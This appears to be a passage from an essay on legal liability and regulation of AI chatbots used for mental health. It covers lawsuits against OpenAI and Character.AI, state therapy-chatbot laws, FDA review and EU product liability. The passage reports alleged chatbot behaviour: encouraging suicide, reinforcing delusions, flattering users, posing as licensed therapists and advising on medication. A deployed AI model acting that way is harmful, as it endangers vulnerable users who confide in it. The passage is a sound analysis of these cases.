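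Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that chatbots encourage emotional bonds through their humanlike manner, long conversations and memory of personal details. Engineers chose all these features, so a lawyer can challenge them as design choices. A company can answer that the same features comfort many people. A jury weighing that answer would be applying something like Colby's test, except that the company has to supply the evidence.

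Consumer protection law offers a grieving family limited remedies. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private claimants must have lost money or property, and can generally recover only what they lost. State attorneys general can use such laws more effectively because they can ask for penalties and court orders.

A state that sues over unlicensed practice usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. This makes such suits useful against chatbots that call themselves therapists, since the false claim is on the screen and the harm is hard to trace. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) mentions several actions by state attorneys general alleging that chatbots encourage self-harm and act as unlicensed medical professionals. Pennsylvania has brought an action against Character.AI, whose users had created hundreds of "therapist" and "psychologist" characters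 by 2024. A disclaimer that everything a character says is invented helps the company, though probably less if the character insists it has a licence.

Private claimants have also begun to argue that chatbots practise medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive. If it did, the claim that it was practising medicine looks fairly strong, because doctors write dose schedules for individual patients. Supportive conversation is harder to classify, since friends and priests offer it without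 a licence.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Even a badly designed chatbot may not have caused a particular death. In a civil case, the claimant must show that it more likely than not played a substantial part. Suppose that using a chatbot multiplies people's risk of suicide by *R*, and that it never prevents a suicide. The probability that it caused any one user's death is then:

(*R* − 1) / *R*

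If 100 in a million users would have died by suicide in a year anyway and 150 do, *R* is 1.5 and the probability that the chatbot caused a given death is one in three. The company has caused 50 deaths, but no family could win on these statistics alone, because that would require *R* to be above 2. If the chatbot also prevents some suicides, the probability is higher than the formula gives, because the chatbot caused more than 50 of the 150 deaths.

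Families usually have better evidence than statistics, because the chat log records what the chatbot wrote in the person's last hours. The company can reply that a person who was already suicidal might have died whatever the chatbot wrote. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a free act that breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

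Another defence is misuse. In November 2025, OpenAI answered a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The argument about the terms seems ethically weak to me, whatever its force in court, because a company with hundreds of millions of users knows that unhappy teenagers will ignore the rules. The referrals matter more, but the tests by Nepal and colleagues showed that a chatbot can recommend help and still handle the rest of the conversation badly.

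When a user harms someone else, the company can argue that it did not know of the danger. A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. California's *Tarasoff* ruling imposed a duty to protect on therapists because of their relationship with the patient. OpenAI can argue that its users are not patients. Its contracts support that argument, but the way people use ChatGPT makes it less clear.

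### Whether a chatbot's words are speech or a product

The First Amendment protects speech, and US judges rarely let anyone sue an author because a reader acted on a book. If a chatbot's replies are speech in the same sense, many of these cases could fail before reaching a jury.

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, led to the best-known ruling on this question. Her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 at the age of 14 after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

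That distinction works well for complaints about a missing age check or a message that appears when a user tries to leave, since both are features of the app. It works less well for sycophancy, which engineers produce through training but users encounter only as words. Conway's ruling was also preliminary and does not bind other courts.

### Where the cases stand

Garcia's case will not resolve the matter, because she and the defendants agreed in January 2026 to end it. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. LegalReader's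 *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) recounts Garcia's allegation that a chatbot presented itself to her son as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. No jury decided whether it did, or whether this contributed to his death.

The Raines say in their suit that their son started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and that it came to encourage his suicide. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Garcia's suit had already raised the question of whether product liability law covers a chatbot, though Tyson & Mendes, a law firm, describes the Raines' suit as apparently the first to do so.

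In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes the Raines' suit among them. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Coordination means only that the cases raise common questions, so one court can manage them together. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the claimants, says the cases arise from GPT-4o.

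More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one filed by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In another, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits it expected to join the coordinated cases. Two claimants say months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In a press release, his family's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the evidence supports this account, OpenAI could not easily argue that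 he would have died anyway.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Their family is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits, one for each estate. OpenAI failed to stop the suit for Soelberg's estate, and that suit can continue alongside the coordinated cases in state court. The court's decision concerns where and when the claims proceed, so it does not show that they are true.

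Florida's Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release. Garcia had also sued Character.AI's founders by name. People who want an identifiable person to answer for a chatbot have reason to welcome such lawsuits, but they come only after the harm, and a settlement may end a case before that person has to explain anything.

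### What Illinois, Nevada and Utah prohibit

Three states passed laws on AI therapy in 2025, before most of these suits began.

| State | What companies may not do | What clinicians may do with AI | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer or advertise therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Use it for paperwork and other support, but not for therapeutic conversation with clients | $10,000 |
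| Nevada | Offer AI programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, or present it as able to | Use it for administrative tasks | $15,000 |
| Utah | Sell or share users' identifiable health information, or hide that the chatbot is AI | No restriction in this law | $2,500 |

Illinois law comes closest to Weizenbaum's position. A licensed therapist may let software draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it, but she may not let it talk to her client as a therapist would, even under close supervision. Legislators could pass this law without denying that such conversations help. It protects both the client's claim to a human therapist and the jobs of therapists.

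Utah took almost the opposite approach. Its law covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the company says they can provide therapy or a reasonable person would believe they can. The company must disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user's first conversation, after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks. It may not use what users type to target advertising at them. A company can gain a legal defence by adopting and filing a detailed safety policy. The law follows the argument from choice, which assumes that an informed adult can look after herself, and adds some protection for privacy.

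None of these laws clearly covers ordinary use of ChatGPT. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Nevada's law targets software programmed for mental health care, and Utah's definition depends on what a reasonable person would think the chatbot can do. A company that describes its product as a general assistant can therefore argue that none of the three applies. Its position would be weaker if the chatbot told a user in Nevada that it was a therapist, because Nevada also forbids programming AI to give that impression.

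Under Illinois's ban, a woman in Chicago can tell ChatGPT about her panic attacks, but her psychologist cannot give her a supervised chatbot for the same purpose. This is the funnelling problem that Palmer and Schwan described, except that here it results from a ban rather than a prescription. Illinois can reply that it did not license ChatGPT either, and that a state should at least stop companies from calling software a therapist.

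### The laws of 2026

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026. Other lists give different totals, partly because "ban" can mean several things. Utah, for example, has a law on therapy chatbots but permits them, so it would appear on a list of laws but not on a list of bans.

Laws on therapy chatbots differ in what they forbid, and these differences matter more than the number of laws. A law that forbids companies from advertising a chatbot as a therapist still lets them offer the same software as a wellness coach. A law that forbids clinicians from delegating therapeutic conversation to a chatbot affects hospitals but not apps that people download at home. Only a law that defines therapy by what the software does could cover a general-purpose assistant, and it would have to distinguish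 treating depression from responding kindly to someone who is sad.

Congress could override some of these state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework urging Congress to replace state rules on AI with lighter federal ones. According to *Today's Goldilocks Problem*, the framework does not address mental health directly and would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children.

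### Companion chatbots, disclosure and breaks

New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are not talking to a person. Companies must give this notice at the start of a user's first conversation each day, and at least every three hours while a conversation continues. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

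A California law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. ChatGPT arguably fits that definition even though OpenAI sells it as an assistant, so the law may cover more of the products people confide in than the therapy laws do.

The reminders are a weak remedy for dependence. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never reach the three-hour mark. In New York she would see only the opening notice, and she probably knows what it says already. At an FDA meeting in November 2025, committee member Tom Maddox said that reminders alone could not overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. The procedures for suicidal users are more useful because they apply whatever the user believes about the chatbot. But they depend on software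 recognising a suicidal message, and neither law requires a person to take responsibility for the user afterwards.

### How the FDA separates wellness from medicine

Whether the FDA regulates a chatbot depends mainly on its intended use. Federal law defines a medical device as something intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that the agency can infer intended use from a company's statements or from how it designs or distributes the product. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a device, while one sold to help people unwind after work probably is not.

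Some software meets the definition of a device but seems so harmless that the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. One example is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" for coping with anxiety.

Companies whose products need review generally follow one of three paths. If a similar device is already on the market, the company can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its own is as safe and effective. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, it makes a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

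This system gives companies a reason to describe treatment as something else. *Today's Goldilocks Problem* says that many makers present their products as general wellness products to avoid FDA oversight. Slingshot AI's Thomas Hull told the November 2025 meeting that its app, Ash, was a low-risk wellness product and repeatedly told users it could not diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman has the better argument about users, because the label reflects what the company intended when it sold the product, which may have little to do with what people type into it.

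### The committee's imaginary patient

The FDA asked its advisers at that meeting to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depression who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes an LLM that imitates a conversation with a therapist, intended for adults aged 22 and over to use alone at home.

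The committee thought such a device could help more people earlier, especially in rural areas. It also listed risks, including invented information, bias and missed signs that a human therapist would notice. Members wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can look like depression. They also wanted the clinician to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse, and they suggested a one-tap button for reaching further help.

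The committee's requests for evidence would rule out much of the existing research. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the committee wanted stronger comparisons than a waiting list, few exclusions, and measures of how well patients function in daily life. It also wanted companies to count the dangerous messages that the software missed. The Therabot trial used a waiting list as its comparison, and Limbic's trial excluded people at risk of self-harm.

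The FDA then asked about selling the device without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression on its own, and extending it to several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered each of these significantly riskier than the original. It would consider sales without a prescription only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed. Members worried that poorer patients would get "bot-based care" while others were treated by people, and they were even more cautious about children.

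This is close to judging chatbots by their results, with a clinician added for safety. But the committee's chair excluded widely available AI tools from the discussion at the start. The advisers spent a day discussing a supervised product that nobody sold, while most people using chatbots for depression used other products.

The committee also discussed who would be responsible for the device but did not resolve the question. One member, Dr. Clarkson, asked whether it would be developers, clinicians or patients. Nicholas Jacobson, from the Therabot team, said that responsibility should rest mainly with developers when the tool itself causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health company Verily pointed out that in practice liability usually falls on whoever deploys the software, because technology companies have nothing like medical malpractice insurance. On that basis, a clinic that deployed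 the device would usually be liable for harm the software caused.

Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to protect themselves from lawsuits by injured patients. His concern has a legal basis. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In 1996, it had allowed such suits over devices cleared through the 510(k) route. A patient's family could therefore have fewer ways to get compensation if the device had premarket approval.

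### A therapy chatbot in use without authorisation

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Two companies advertise that the FDA has promised them a faster review, but a faster review does not guarantee approval.

The FDA does authorise other psychiatric software. In October 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Patients use it alongside outpatient care that a clinician manages (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). So the FDA is willing to authorise software for severe illness if a clinician remains in charge of the patient.

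Limbic's Unpacked, a generative therapy service, is nevertheless treating patients with the FDA's knowledge. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has admitted Limbic and another mental health company, SonderMind, to TEMPO, the agency's pilot for devices it has not yet authorised. Unpacked telephones people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and an AI voice delivers CBT in scheduled sessions, which last 20 minutes according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

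According to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, Limbic's licensed clinicians review sessions, receive safety alerts as they happen and can take over. Limbic does not accept people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, or frail patients over 80. Of the arrangements now in use, this one is probably closest to the third view. A patient has an identifiable clinician who can intervene, and Limbic both employs the clinician and controls the software, so it cannot easily shift blame from one to the other.

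Much depends on the alerts. Innolitics reports that Limbic's published model for detecting risk had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of dangerous messages that the model catches (*c*) with the share of its alerts that are correct (*a*):

F1 = 2*ca* / (*c* + *a*)

A model would score 0.69 if it caught 69% of dangerous messages and was right in 69% of its alerts, or if it caught 95% and was right in about 54%. The second model would miss one dangerous message in twenty instead of nearly a third, but it would give clinicians many more false alarms. You can't tell from the score alone which kind of model Limbic has. Limbic's exclusions and its clinicians' reviews should catch some of what the model misses, but a patient who was not suicidal on joining can become so later.

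Federal and state policy also conflict over Unpacked. Illinois forbids clinicians to let AI conduct therapeutic conversations, so the service appears to be illegal there even though the FDA has admitted it to the pilot. When the FDA announced the pilot, FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) complained that it was unclear how a company should ask to be excused from the usual requirements.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI medical devices in general. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's paper suggests rating risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper treats software for patients as potentially riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise mistakes.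 Companies would test a device's knowledge and safety much as examiners test a trainee clinician, then check how it performed in realistic conditions.

The paper also raises the problem of a therapy company that rents its LLM. The LLM's developer could give the FDA confidential information about the model, but the therapy company would still have to show that its own product was safe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would get help sooner, but the first ones would be helping to test the product. Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper does not propose any change in policy.

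### The European Union's approach to liability

The European Union has answered by statute some questions that American judges are still considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software is a product, medically recognised psychological harm is an injury, and the claimant does not have to show that the company was careless.

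It also makes evidence easier to get. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows is likely. This would help a family that cannot explain why an LLM wrote a particular reply, but not one that can show only a one-in-three probability of a defect or causal link.

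The directive reflects the idea that someone can owe compensation without deserving blame, as when a parent pays for a neighbour's window that their child broke. It does not require anyone to watch over the user before harm occurs. Companies may also revive the argument about speech in another form, by saying that bad advice is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The directive offers nothing to a user who has grown lonelier without developing a recognised illness, or who loses her only confidant when the company withdraws a model.
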